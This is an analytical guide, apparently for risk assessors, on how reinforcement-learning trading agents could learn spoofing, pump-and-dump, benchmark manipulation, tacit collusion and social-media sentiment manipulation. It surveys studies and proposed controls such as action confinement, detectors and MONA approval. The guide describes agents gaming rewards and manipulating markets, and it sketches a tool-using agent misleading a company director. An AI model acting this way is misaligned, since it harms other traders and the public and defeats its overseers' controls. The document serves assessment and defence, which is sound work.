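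The detector is the weakest part of the evidence, because Byrd trained it on a spoofer he had written. Its only inputs are whether each action places or cancels an order and whether the order is to buy or sell. A high activation therefore means that the agent's orders resemble those of this one spoofer. The order-book traders' losses are better evidence, because those are the traders spoofing hurts.

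Those losses also complicate Byrd's proposed remedy. He trained further agents with all six actions and used the detector to discourage anything that looked like spoofing. Activation fell to between 0.04 and 0.07, and the agents still made about $20,000 to $22,000 a day, so Byrd concludes that they earned high profits without learning to spoof. But the order-book traders still lost about $85,000 each per day, nearly fifty times what they lost to the restricted agent. Some of that loss may come from legitimate competition, or the agents may have found a way to mislead the same traders without the detector noticing. Byrd acknowledges that his method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises.

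*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) represents a growing portfolio as a small grid, in which a trader moves from square to square by buying or selling two contracts. An obstacle on the grid represents a shortage of people to trade with. The model gives each honest move a manipulative counterpart, which can shift the obstacle out of the way. From one square, a manipulative trader reaches the target in two moves instead of the four an honest trader needs.

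Martínez-Miranda and colleagues gave the computer the rules of the grid, so it did not have to discover any of this. They used value iteration, a method that directly calculates the best action in every square. With equal penalties for both kinds of move, manipulation was among the best actions in most squares. When they raised the penalty for a manipulative move from 1 to as much as 4.53, to represent a fine, only honest moves remained optimal. When they reduced the chance of manipulation working, so that it shifted the obstacle only 10% of the time, it was still optimal in some squares.

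This is useful evidence about incentives, though the designers chose a grid where manipulation could be profitable and say it might not be in others. It has little bearing on reach, because a developer who lists "manipulative buy" as a permitted action already knows that the agent can manipulate. Byrd's experiment is more informative for an assessor because every item on his list of permitted actions looks harmless.

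### Market conditions that make manipulation optimal

Both studies depend on a particular simulated world. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas look instead for conditions that anyone can check against real market data. Their agent is a market maker, which earns money from the spread, the difference between the price at which it offers to buy and the slightly higher price at which it offers to sell.

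At regular intervals the agent observes its inventory and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. The book counts as buy-heavy when the volume of buy orders at the best price is more than twice the volume of sell orders. The agent can offer to buy or sell one share, place a large order on either side, trade immediately at the other side's price, or do nothing. Any order that does not fill within the interval disappears. The reward for each interval is

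change in wealth − αq²

where q is the inventory after the action, positive for shares it owns and negative for shares it owes. The number α sets how strongly the agent avoids holding a large inventory.

Let a be the chance that an offer to sell fills within one interval, and b the chance that an offer to buy does. Both depend on the tilt of the book. The main theorem requires the following conditions.

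1. Offers to sell fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one: a(sell-heavy) < a(neutral) < a(buy-heavy). For offers to buy, the order is reversed.
2. In a buy-heavy book, an offer to sell is likelier to fill than an offer to buy: b(buy-heavy) < a(buy-heavy). In a sell-heavy book it is less likely: a(sell-heavy) < b(sell-heavy).
3. A large order tilts the book towards its own side for the next interval.
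4. The spread is greater than zero, and the agent gives some weight to future rewards.

If these conditions hold, there is a range of values of α for which the best strategy manipulates the book by placing a large order on one side, then an order on the opposite side in the next interval. Any algorithm that finds the best stationary strategy, meaning one that depends only on the current state, will manipulate if its owner has set α within that range. Outside the range it may not, because an agent with a strong enough aversion to inventory will sell at once and pay the spread.

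Trading in Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023 shows why the sequence can be profitable. The table gives the chance that an order at the best price filled within five seconds.

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Offer to buy | 62% | 52% | 47% |

An agent that owns Apple shares and faces a neutral order book has a 48% chance of selling one in the next five seconds. If it first places a large buy order that tilts the book, its chance of selling one in the following interval rises to 58%. The risk is that the large order fills and leaves it with more shares.

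In later slides, *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) report that the second condition held for Apple, Amazon and Intel at intervals of half a second, one second and five seconds. They also weaken the third condition, so that a large order need not tilt the book every time, as long as it makes the desired tilt more likely and each of the other two less likely.

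The proof covers a wide range of learning methods, including Q-learning with enough experience, so a developer cannot avoid the result by switching between them. However, it assumes that the agent finds the best strategy, which is what an assessor needs to predict. It shows that the agent can use the sequence and would benefit from it, but not whether an agent with a month's experience would have found it. Cartea and colleagues correctly stress that they gave the agent no spoofing action, but they did give it a large order that disappears within seconds, which is most of what spoofing requires.

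Some of the manipulation they found is not spoofing in the usual sense. In one case, with Amazon's shares, the strategy was optimal only when the agent would prefer its large order to fill, because it could expect to resell the share quickly in the tilted order book. The slides treat this case separately and use "spoofing" only when the agent would prefer the order not to fill. A compliance rule that covers only orders the trader hopes to cancel would miss the Amazon case.

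Under the theorem, manipulation also depends on settings that a developer might adjust for other reasons. The agent manipulates more often when it is more tolerant of inventory, so a manager who lowers α to make it trade more freely could push it into the range where it manipulates, without giving it any new actions. A narrower spread makes manipulation less frequent, and at a spread of zero the agent has no reason to manipulate.

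An agent can also benefit from manipulative orders that another agent places. When Cartea and colleagues let two market makers learn in the same market, one could profit from the tilt the other created. In one test with half-second intervals and equal starting inventories, the first averaged 1.2 manipulative sequences over fifty intervals and the second averaged 15.2, so examining only the first agent's orders would have revealed little of the manipulation.

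### Manipulation by buying and selling alone

Byrd's restricted agent could not choose how much to buy, so its results don't show that an agent without passive orders or cancellation is safe. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) let an agent choose only how much to trade. At each of 21 steps it can buy or sell any amount up to a limit, and it must end with no shares.

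In this market, large orders move the price more than small ones, but much less than proportionally. An order twenty times the size has only about 1.35 times the effect. Twenty small purchases of equal size therefore raise the price by twenty units, while a single sale of all the shares lowers it by about 1.35 units. The trader buys slowly, sells everything at the end and keeps some of the difference, which is known as pump and dump. An extra charge that grows with the size of each trade limits this strategy.

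After 500 training episodes, the agent had settled on buying for twenty steps and selling on the last. At intermediate volatility, this strategy was profitable and did better than a rival method that knew the correct form of the market but had to estimate its parameters from data. At high volatility, neither method found a profitable manipulation.

The result is less striking than it sounds because the designers supplied part of the pattern here too. The rule that the agent must end with no shares forces the final sale. The reward, as Tsaknaki and colleagues write it, also increases with the value of shares the agent buys, and they note that reversing the sign of that term makes it sell first instead. The market's response to order size is also an assumption, and with their other settings the trick would lose money if price impact rose in proportion to size. Even so, the profit in such a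 market depends on neither false orders nor cancellation, so removing both would not close the route. A developer would have to restrict how much the agent can trade.

### Trading in one market to gain in another

All the agents so far made their profit in the market where they traded. An agent that uses an outside route often trades in one market and profits elsewhere, as when it holds a contract that pays according to a published figure and can influence that figure through its trades. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, studies figures of this kind. A financial benchmark is an estimate of a market value or reference rate that people use for many purposes, and its publisher often calculates it from data produced by parties who have a reason to distort the benchmark.

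Suppose a benchmark is the average price of the last trades of the day, and a trader holds a contract that pays £50,000 for every penny the benchmark rises. The trader buys shares at inflated prices near the close, loses £30,000 on them and raises the benchmark by two pence. The contract gains £100,000, so the trader makes £70,000 overall, although someone who saw only the share trades would think the trader was incompetent.

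*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) tests this in a simulated market. The background traders follow zero-intelligence strategies. The manipulator uses either a manipulative zero-intelligence strategy or one learned through deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network. The manipulator does worse in the market when it manipulates, but it gains significantly more from the benchmark. Counting that gain, the traders as a group are better off. The costs fall on the market itself and on anyone outside it whose investments depend on the benchmark moving the other way.

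The 2019 study found the same pattern when every trader, including the manipulator, followed a zero-intelligence strategy, so even very simple programs can manipulate a benchmark. The later study adds a learning method that produces the strategy. Among experiments with trained agents that only trade, the later study comes closest to an outside route, because the manipulator accepts a loss in the market to gain a payoff elsewhere.

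It still leaves out the hardest part of many outside routes, which is changing someone's mind. The manipulator can skip that step with a benchmark because a fixed formula calculates it from trades. A board that sees its share price fall may cancel a mine, ask its bankers for an explanation, or ignore the price. The result therefore applies well to contracts that settle on a formula, but poorly to those that depend on a decision.

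An assessor should compare the markets the agent trades in with the payoffs that enter its reward. An agent that trades only shares may still have a route through a benchmark if its reward is the value of a whole fund and another desk in that fund holds a contract tied to that benchmark. That contract would not appear on the agent's list of permitted trades.

### Applying the check to the three agents

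Byrd's and Cartea's results suggest that the order-book agent can influence other traders within seconds, but it has little influence beyond them. It trades one stock, and its reward includes no contract that settles on a benchmark. Its orders could influence the company's directors only by moving the share price far enough, and for long enough, for them to notice. A cap on the agent's total position would probably prevent that, but a cap on the size of each order would not, because the agent can place many orders.

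Ranking the two agents by the number of actions each can take would put them in the wrong order, because the large-position agent has fewer actions but they reach further. It cannot write to anyone, but its sales can lower a share price for days, and a board or lender may respond to the lower price through price feedback. It can also move a benchmark, and it may hold positions that depend on one.

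Developers can easily overlook this because of how they train such agents. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) finds that most studies of portfolio management assume that the agent's actions barely affect the market. In a simulator built on that assumption, selling a tenth of a company affects neither its share price nor its board. Once the agent starts trading real money, the same permitted actions can affect both. It cannot have learned an outside route in training, but it could later if it keeps learning.

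A list of permitted actions is almost useless for assessing the tool-using agent, because "send an email" covers both a question about a dividend and a forged resignation letter. The assessor has to ask who will read the agent's messages, whether those readers will believe them, and which accounts and systems the agent can log in to. A browser that the developer intended only for research may also let the agent post comments, fill in forms or place orders for goods.

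Some experimental evidence suggests that an agent will use such a tool for profit. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a trading agent control of a language model that could post to a social media feed read by other traders in a simulated market. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts. It learned this by trial and error, using what Byrd describes as a refinement of Q-learning.

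The posts influenced other traders, so the agent was still manipulating a market and had not changed an outside event. But it would need no new permission to reach a journalist or a company director with the same tool, so it is much closer to influencing outside events than an agent that can only trade.

### Whether confining the actions is enough

Byrd's restricted agent is a strong argument for confinement. It had the same incentive to spoof as the unrestricted agent and the same victims to exploit, but it could not place the false orders. Confinement also has an advantage over monitoring, because a detector has to recognise the harmful behaviour, whereas removing an action prevents every strategy that depends on it, including those nobody has thought of.

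The objection is that every trading agent must be able to trade, and trades alone can affect a firm. This is true only for agents with enough capital, and how much is enough depends on the event. In the copper-mine example, the short seller had to push the share price down by 4% and needed the board to cancel more than 40% of the time. Tsaknaki and colleagues put the daily volatility of Microsoft's shares in April 2018 at 2.6%. An agent whose entire permitted position could move such a price by only 0.1% would have no realistic prospect of influencing the directors, because its effect would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily movement.

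Confinement can therefore be enough for a small agent that only trades, provided the limits cover its total position as well as each order, and its reward includes no payoff from a benchmark or other measure that small trades can shift. It is not enough for the large-position agent, because a limit low enough to protect every board and lender would prevent the agent from managing a large fund. For the tool-using agent, the most important restriction is on communication. If a person who knows what the agent holds must approve every outgoing message, the agent's reach depends on what that person approves.

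Firms have a commercial incentive to loosen all these limits. In Byrd's market, the agents with all six actions earned about fifty times as much as the restricted agent, even when the detector discouraged them from spoofing. A firm that saw figures like those would want to permit passive orders, and might have a legitimate reason to. Limits can also fail when a firm runs many agents. If it runs fifty and each can move a share price by 0.1%, together they could move it by as much as 5%. A limit on each agent therefore protects the board of the company whose shares are traded only if the firm also limits the total.

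## Check how long a delay between action and profit the agent can learn from

A learning agent gains little from being able to reach a company's board if the board takes a month to respond. By the time the board's decision moves the share price, the agent has made many other trades, and the learning process has to work out which action caused the profit. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Whether the agent can solve it depends first on its horizon. The developer sets the horizon, often without thinking of it as a horizon, by choosing the discount factor, the time between decisions and the point at which a training episode ends.

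### The discount factor and the length of a step

With a discount factor of γ, a reward n steps away keeps γⁿ of its value. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of the agent's effective horizon. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps. A profit 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value, and one 500 steps away keeps less than 1%.

The agent's horizon in real time depends on how often it decides. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that decides once a second has a horizon of 100 seconds. A profit one trading day later, after 23,400 seconds, has a weight of 0.99²³⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰², so even a trillion pounds would have a negligible discounted value. If the agent decides once a day, a profit 21 trading days later has a weight of 0.81.

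| Time between decisions (γ = 0.99) | Effective horizon | Weight of a profit one trading day later | Weight of a profit 21 trading days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 100 seconds | Practically none | Practically none |
| One minute | 100 minutes | 2% | Practically none |
| One day | 100 trading days | 99% | 81% |
| 21 trading days | About eight years | Usually 100%, within the same step | 99% |

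An assessor who knows only that γ is 0.99 therefore can't tell whether the agent could learn to influence a board.

Within the horizon, discounting works like an interest rate. An action that costs the daily agent £100 now is worth taking only if it brings in more than about £124 21 trading days later.

A developer could lengthen the order-book agent's horizon by raising γ. A profit one day later would keep half its weight if γ were about 0.99997. But Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that Q-learning did worse when the discount factor was very close to 1, a weakness they describe as well known in computer science. An agent that decides every second is therefore unlikely to learn a route to profit that takes weeks, unless some of the reward arrives much sooner.

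### Profits that arrive before the event

Some of the profit often arrives before the event, because a share price moves when traders begin to expect the event. Suppose the large-position agent has shorted the copper company's shares at 100. On day 5 a newspaper reports that the directors have doubts about the mine, and the price falls to 92. On day 21 the board cancels the mine, and the price falls to 90.

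If the reward counts a profit only when the agent closes a position, and the agent closes this one on day 21, it earns 10 a share that day. Many funds instead mark positions to market, which means revaluing open positions at current prices. With daily marking, the agent earns 8 a share on day 5 and the other 2 on day 21. At a discount factor of 0.99, marking raises the profit's value on day 0 only from 8.1 to 9.2 a share. At 0.9, which gives a horizon of ten days, marking raises it from 1.1 to 4.9.

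The relevant delay is therefore the time from the agent's action to the first price move it causes, which can be much shorter than the time to the event. The agent may profit even if the event never happens, if it closes its position while traders still expect the event.

Even the 16-minute fall in Emulex's shares after the hoax lasted nearly ten times the horizon of an agent that decides once a second with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99. If such an agent received the hoaxer's $54,000 profit in one payment 16 minutes after acting, discounting would reduce the payment's value to about $3.50. With marking to market every second, gains from the early part of the fall would be discounted far less.

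However, marking to market also rewards the agent for moving the price temporarily. In the earlier copper-mine example, the short position would show a gain of 2 a share once the trader had pushed the price down to 96, but the gain would disappear when the trader bought the shares back. An agent with a horizon shorter than its holding period would count the gain and largely ignore the later loss. It might learn to sell heavily for that reason alone, and the board might cancel the mine as a result, even if the agent's horizon was too short for it to learn to influence the board.

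### How credit reaches the earlier action

Q-learning passes credit for a profit backwards along a chain of states, because each update includes the value of the next state. If only the last step earns a reward, the first run through the chain raises the estimate for the last action, the second run raises the estimate for the action before it, and so on. With 21 daily steps and a table that starts empty, the first action's estimate cannot change until the agent has been through the chain about 21 times. If the delay is one trading day and the agent makes a decision every second, it would need about 23,400 runs. Some other methods score a whole episode at once, which avoids this wait but gives credit to many actions that had nothing to do with the profit.

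Credit for a profit can pass back to an earlier action only through states that the agent can tell apart. Suppose a tool-using agent learns by this method, and its state contains only its holdings and the share price. It writes to a board and the directors begin to doubt the project, but neither its holdings nor the share price changes for two weeks. During that time, its state is the same as if it had never written. The eventual profit raises the value of that state whether or not the agent wrote, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer writing to doing nothing. If its state also recorded that it had sent a letter or received a reply, the two cases would look different and the letter could get credit for the profit. An assessor therefore needs to know what the agent remembers as well as its discount factor.

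The end of an episode can prevent the agent from learning from any later profit. Developers often train an agent on one simulated day at a time and then reset the market. If the program treats the close of trading as terminal, the last update includes no future value, and a profit on the following day earns no credit even with γ at 1. If the program instead adds the estimated value of the state at the close, the horizon extends into the next day. Valuing the agent's remaining shares at the closing price gives partial credit for later profits, because that price already reflects what traders expect.

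### Tacit collusion as a test

When firms keep prices high without any agreement, each could gain today by undercutting the others, and a rational firm would hold back only if undercutting would cost it more later. If learning programs hold back for this reason, they have learned from a delayed effect of their own actions on another party's decisions. Influencing events outside markets has the same structure, except that the other party would be a board or a lender instead of a competitor.

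Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. In each period the programs chose among 15 prices, and the only thing they observed was the pair of prices from the period before. The discount factor was 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 periods. In each of 1,000 sessions, the programs usually played until neither one's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The outcome measure was

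profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

where the competitive profit is what the firms would earn if each set its best price for a single round. The average profit gain was 85%.

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program responded by cutting its own price, by about 13% when the starting price was 1.78, and in most cases prices were back at their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. They concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting.

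The profit gain fell as the discount factor fell, to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35. At that setting, a loss five periods away counts for about half of one per cent of its full value. The 16% overstates the remaining collusion, because the programs could not choose the exact competitive price, and choosing the next available price above it would alone produce a gain of about 12%. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned only a small gain.

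At discount factors below 0.35, the profit gain rose again slightly, though a shorter horizon should have made collusion harder. Calvano and colleagues think this happened because a lower discount factor also makes the program replace its old estimates faster, which can disrupt learning. The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, changing the discount factor changes both the weight the program gives to future profit and the speed at which it replaces its estimates.

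### Price triggers and biased learning

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the closest evidence for trading. It replaces the well-informed speculators in a model market with Q-learning programs. In each period, two programs trade a new short-lived asset, comparable to an option about to expire, and both receive its eventual value as an input. Some other investors trade at random, and others buy more when the price is low but don't follow news about the asset's value. A market maker sees the combined orders from the programs and the random traders and sets the price.

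When the speculators trade heavily on what they know, the price moves close to the asset's true value and leaves them little profit. Together they would earn more by trading lightly, but each could gain in the current period by trading more. The discount factor is again 0.95, and each program observes the current asset's value and the previous period's price and value. The experiment ran 1,000 sessions for each market setting, and sessions took about 20 million to 50 billion periods to settle.

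With little random trading and many investors who ignored news, the average profit gain was about 75%. But the speculators' profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, and even a perfect cartel's would have been only about 13% above it.

The programs sustained these profits with a price-trigger strategy. They traded lightly after the price had moved moderately in the previous period, and heavily after it had moved a lot. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order that pushed the price against the speculators. When the order was 0.25% of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. When it was 2.5%, 11.5% or 15%, they traded more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts each time, and the reaction continued weakly in the period after that. When Dou and colleagues stopped showing the programs the previous price, the profit gain dropped to zero.

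The programs learned to trade lightly by trial and error, without any theory of punishment. Early in training, while the other program was choosing at random, heavy trading was profitable, so both programs learned to choose it. Once both were trading heavily, their profits fell, and they lowered their estimates of heavy trading's value. Through occasional experiments, they then found that light trading was better after a moderate price move. When both traded lightly, the next price move was also moderate, which returned them to the same profitable state. Each program's estimate of the value of trading lightly came to include the value of that next state.

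Profits also stayed above the competitive level when there was a thousand times as much random trading, but for a different reason. When Dou and colleagues made one speculator trade more heavily for a period, the other did not respond, because the previous price depended mainly on random orders and revealed little about what the first speculator had done.

Here the programs traded lightly because of a bias in learning. Suppose heavy trading earns 6 on average and light trading earns 5, and a program has estimated both correctly. If it ignores future rewards and has a learning rate of 0.01, one unlucky loss of 144 lowers its estimate for heavy trading from 6 to 4.5. The program then switches to light trading and seldom tries heavy trading again, so the error persists. A lucky gain of 156 would raise the estimate to 7.5, but the program would keep trading heavily and later results would correct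 the error. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and each program ends up trading more cautiously than is best for it individually, although their joint caution earns them extra profit.

Dou and colleagues call the price-trigger mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the biased one "artificial stupidity". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling either one collusion because the programs made no agreement and had no intent. The name matters to a regulator, but assessing an agent's horizon requires knowing whether later profits changed its behaviour. A higher discount factor increased the profit gain in the price-trigger case but had little effect in the biased case, so high profits alone are not evidence that an agent has learned from a delay.

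### Whether the punishment is real

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reviews arguments that the apparent punishment in Calvano's pricing game may also be a learning failure. Abada and Lambin attributed the high prices to insufficient exploration. Den Boer and colleagues showed that strategies that are neither stable nor designed to punish can produce a price cut followed by a recovery. Epivent and Lambin found that a forced price rise set off the same price war as a forced cut. Calvano's group replied in a later paper that the collusion was genuine, because of how the programs responded to undercutting and because the result depended on the discount factor.

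*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, gives conditions under which Q-learners charge high prices without any punishment, and others under which they behave as if one deviation ended cooperation permanently. Both sides could therefore be right about different markets.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the most thorough check. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in Calvano's pricing game, then stopped all learning and examined the finished strategies. The original pattern reappeared, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price, the other still cut its own in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, every combination of prices eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so high prices would return after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their starting price 70% of the time, though they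 took about 14 periods instead of five.

Calvano and colleagues had reported almost the same result, that in 92% of sessions prices returned to their long-run level from any starting point. They took this as a sign that the programs had learned to restart cooperation. They also argued that a purely mechanical return could not easily explain why both programs lowered their prices further after a small forced cut. The results for forced price rises weaken that argument, because programs that also cut prices after a rise are not responding specifically to undercutting.

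Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each program's best possible strategy, including longer plans that undercut repeatedly, assuming its partner's strategy stayed fixed. Switching to that strategy would have raised discounted profits by 17.5% on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing their best response. They conclude that collusion survived because the programs had never tried the profitable deviations. Unlike Calvano's, their training reset the game every 10,000 steps. But when they retrained five pairs without resets, the best strategy still gained 10.4%.

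Whether or not the high prices count as collusion, nearly all the programs missed a more profitable plan, despite having a horizon of 20 periods, only 225 possible states and two million periods of training. A long enough horizon lets an agent learn from a delayed profit, such as one from influencing events outside markets, but doesn't ensure that the agent will find it.

The audit did not vary the discount factor, so it is weaker evidence that the programs learned nothing from delayed profits. Calvano warns that the discount factor also affects the speed of learning, but comparing the two kinds of collusion in the trading experiment helps separate that effect from the weight the programs give to later profits. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues report that in the biased case, profits depended mainly on how fast the programs replaced old estimates, and the discount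 factor had little impact. If the discount factor worked mainly by changing the speed of learning, it should have mattered there too. But it mattered where prices revealed what the other program had done, which suggests that its effect came from the weight given to later profits.

Price-trigger collusion, unlike collusion through biased learning, is therefore reasonable evidence that simple agents can learn from delayed effects, but only over short delays. In the trading market the programs reacted for about two periods, and in the pricing game prices recovered within about seven. For an agent that acts once a day, a board that takes 21 trading days to respond is well beyond that range, even if the agent's discount factor would give the profit plenty of weight.

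What an agent learns about delayed responses may also fail with a new partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before further learning restored most of it. In a test with learning switched off, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that a similar measure based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) explains that Q-learning is too slow to learn in live markets, so firms usually have to train in simulation. An agent that learned to exploit a simulated board's reaction to its trades might therefore lose money against a real board until it relearned.

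Most of these results come from Q-learning, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence firms widely use it to set prices. Faster methods might learn from longer delays, but these experiments don't show how much longer.

### Selecting agents can restore the incentive

A developer can remove the incentive to use slow routes from the agent's own learning by setting γ to 0, so that each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. But many firms also choose which agents to keep, and that choice can have a much longer horizon.

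*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that change the data they will later encounter. One training method it discusses, population-based training, trains many learners at once. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their learned parameters and settings such as the learning rate. This outer process can therefore select for learners that change their surroundings profitably, even if their own learning gives them no reason to.

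Suppose a fund runs ten large-position agents with γ set to 0. One of them happens to have a habit of selling shares in companies with doubtful projects. Each sale costs 1 on the day and brings in 10 a month later, when some of the boards cancel their projects. The agent's own learning counts only the loss of 1. But the fund ranks its agents every quarter by total profit, which includes the net gain of 9 from each sale, and replaces the worst two with copies of the best two. If agents with the habit always rank highest and don't lose it between rankings, the habit spreads to all ten in five rounds.

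This counts as discovery because the habit spreads through the profit from cancelled projects, even though no agent's own learning ever credited the habit with that profit. The result depends on whether the fund's copying or each agent's learning has the stronger effect. Between rankings, learning works against a habit that loses money on the day, and might remove it before the fund makes any copies. Learning doesn't work against the habit if the sale costs nothing on the day.

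Even without formal population-based training, a fund can end up selecting agents that influence events. A manager who retires unprofitable agents each year and starts new ones from the best performer's parameters is doing much the same thing. This selection can favour influence only if it uses live results, because the recorded prices in a backtest don't respond to the agent. Selecting on backtests may still favour agents that predict events well. An assessor should ask how the firm chooses between agents, over what period it measures their profits, and what it copies from the winners.

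### Replacing later profits with approval

Setting γ to 0 also has an obvious cost, since a useful trading agent sometimes has to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of that foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

at each step, and receives no credit for rewards at later steps. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can learn to take a step that pays off next month, but only if the overseer judges in advance that it is a good idea.

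MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent learns a series of actions that earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose a tool-using agent sells a company's shares short, befriends a director over several weeks and then passes on a misleading report. Under ordinary training, the final profit could reinforce every step. MONA would reinforce the friendly messages only if they brought immediate reward or the overseer approved of them. An overseer who saw no legitimate reason to write to the director would not approve, so training would give the agent no incentive to learn the plan.

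Farquhar and colleagues present this as a trade-off because the agent can still learn single-step reward hacking, which they consider easier to deal with. The length of a step is therefore crucial for a trading agent. If the developer treats a whole month of trades and messages as one step and rewards the month's profit, the short sale, the letter and the board's response can all fall within that step. Training that ignores later steps would then still reinforce the whole plan. To prevent this, the developer would have to approve or reject each message separately and not count the month's profit as the reward for sending it.

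The overseer must also judge actions before knowing how they turned out. If the overseer starts approving letters to directors because earlier letters came before profitable months, those profits again influence the agent's training, through the overseer's approval. An overseer whose bonus depends on the fund's profits might approve such letters even without that evidence. MONA can stop an agent from learning a delayed plan that its overseer doesn't understand, but it protects much less against one that the overseer understands and likes.

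## Estimate whether trial and error would find the route

An agent that learns by trial and error discovers an outside route only if it tries the route and then notices that the route is profitable. An agent with thousands of possible actions may never try a profitable sequence, even one whose profit would have been unmistakable the first time. An agent with few actions may happen on a profitable sequence every day but never distinguish the profit from luck. An assessor can roughly estimate how hard each step is with a few lines of arithmetic.

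### The odds of trying the right sequence

Suppose a route takes five particular actions in a particular order, and the agent picks every action at random with equal probability. With six actions to choose from, its chance of picking the right sequence is 1 in 7,776 (6⁵). With a thousand, the chance is 1 in 10¹⁵. An agent that acts once a second during trading hours would take, on average, about a third of a trading day to complete the route if it had six actions to choose from, and about 170 million years if it had a thousand.

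Learning agents seldom act entirely at random. Suppose the order-book agent has six actions, picks one at random on a tenth of its steps and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best. If all five steps of the route differ from what it would normally do, its chance of completing the route falls to 1 in 778 million, or about once in 130 years. If three of the five match its usual behaviour, the chance is about 1 in 4,700, or about five times a day. The chance therefore depends much more on how many steps depart from the agent's ordinary trading than on the length of the route.

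A broad action space also contains more routes, which partly makes up for the lower chance of finding any one of them. But an agent with a thousand actions would need about 130 billion different working sequences to have the same chance of success as an agent with six actions and one working sequence. Such a large number is more plausible than it sounds because many actions do nearly the same thing. If any of a hundred differently worded emails would work at each step, the chance of success rises from 1 in 10¹⁵ to 1 in 100,000. An assessor should therefore count actions that have different effects, not every action the program permits.

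Exploration researchers use artificial problems with the same structure. In DeepSea, an agent crosses a grid and finds a treasure only if it picks the right one of two actions at each of N steps. According to *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026), a random policy succeeds with probability 2⁻ᴺ per episode, so it needs on average about a thousand episodes for ten steps and 10¹⁵ for fifty. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives the same exponential growth for a chain of states in which one wrong action ends the episode.

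Better exploration can avoid this growth. An agent that explores deeply tracks what it is uncertain about and plans several steps ahead to reach unfamiliar states. According to *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), only agents like this can be expected to learn from an amount of experience that grows as a power of the problem's size instead of exponentially. In its tests of several agents, run for 10,000 episodes on grids of 10 to 50 steps, the only one that scored well was designed for efficient exploration. Tsaknaki and colleagues, and Byrd, trained trading agents that explore more crudely, by adding random noise to each action.

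A long route can still be easy to find if it repeats one action. To unsettle a board through its share price, the large-position agent might only have to sell every day for two weeks. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) studies agents that hold a random action for several steps. Such an agent could find the two-week sale by choosing "sell" once and holding it. This advantage disappears in an environment arranged to work against repeated actions, and it would largely disappear on a route that mixes short sales, letters and purchases.

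### When the steps along the way pay

Trial and error is far more likely to find the route if each correct step earns its own reward, because the agent can then learn the steps one at a time. A five-step route then takes about 30 attempts if the agent chooses among six actions at each step, and about 5,000 if it chooses among a thousand. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* notes that one standard control problem takes fewer than a dozen episodes when rewards come at every stage.

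Marking positions to market can supply these intermediate rewards. Suppose a tool-using agent has sold a company's shares short and would profit if a regulator investigated the company. The share price may fall a little when a journalist asks the company for comment, further when the article appears, and further again when the regulator opens an inquiry. An agent whose reward rises with each fall in the price could learn to contact journalists long before any of its attempts led to an inquiry.

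The early steps of many outside routes lose money. A short sale costs fees before it earns anything, and a purchase intended to influence someone may raise the price the agent pays. Each loss trains the agent to avoid that step, making it less likely to find the route than if the step had earned nothing. A small, reliable profit elsewhere can also discourage exploration. *Space-sampled Value Decay* describes a test problem called RiverSwim, in which an agent can earn 5 per step by staying at one end of a river or 10,000 per step at the other end, which it can reach only by swimming against the current for many steps. Similarly, an order-book agent that earns a steady income from the spread could lose some of it by exploring.

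Some agents stop exploring the market altogether. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) describes a common failure in which market-making agents learn to offer no trades, because doing nothing earns exactly zero while learning to trade loses money at first. An agent that has settled on doing nothing will not find a route outside the market that requires holding a position.

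### How many trials it takes to notice a profit

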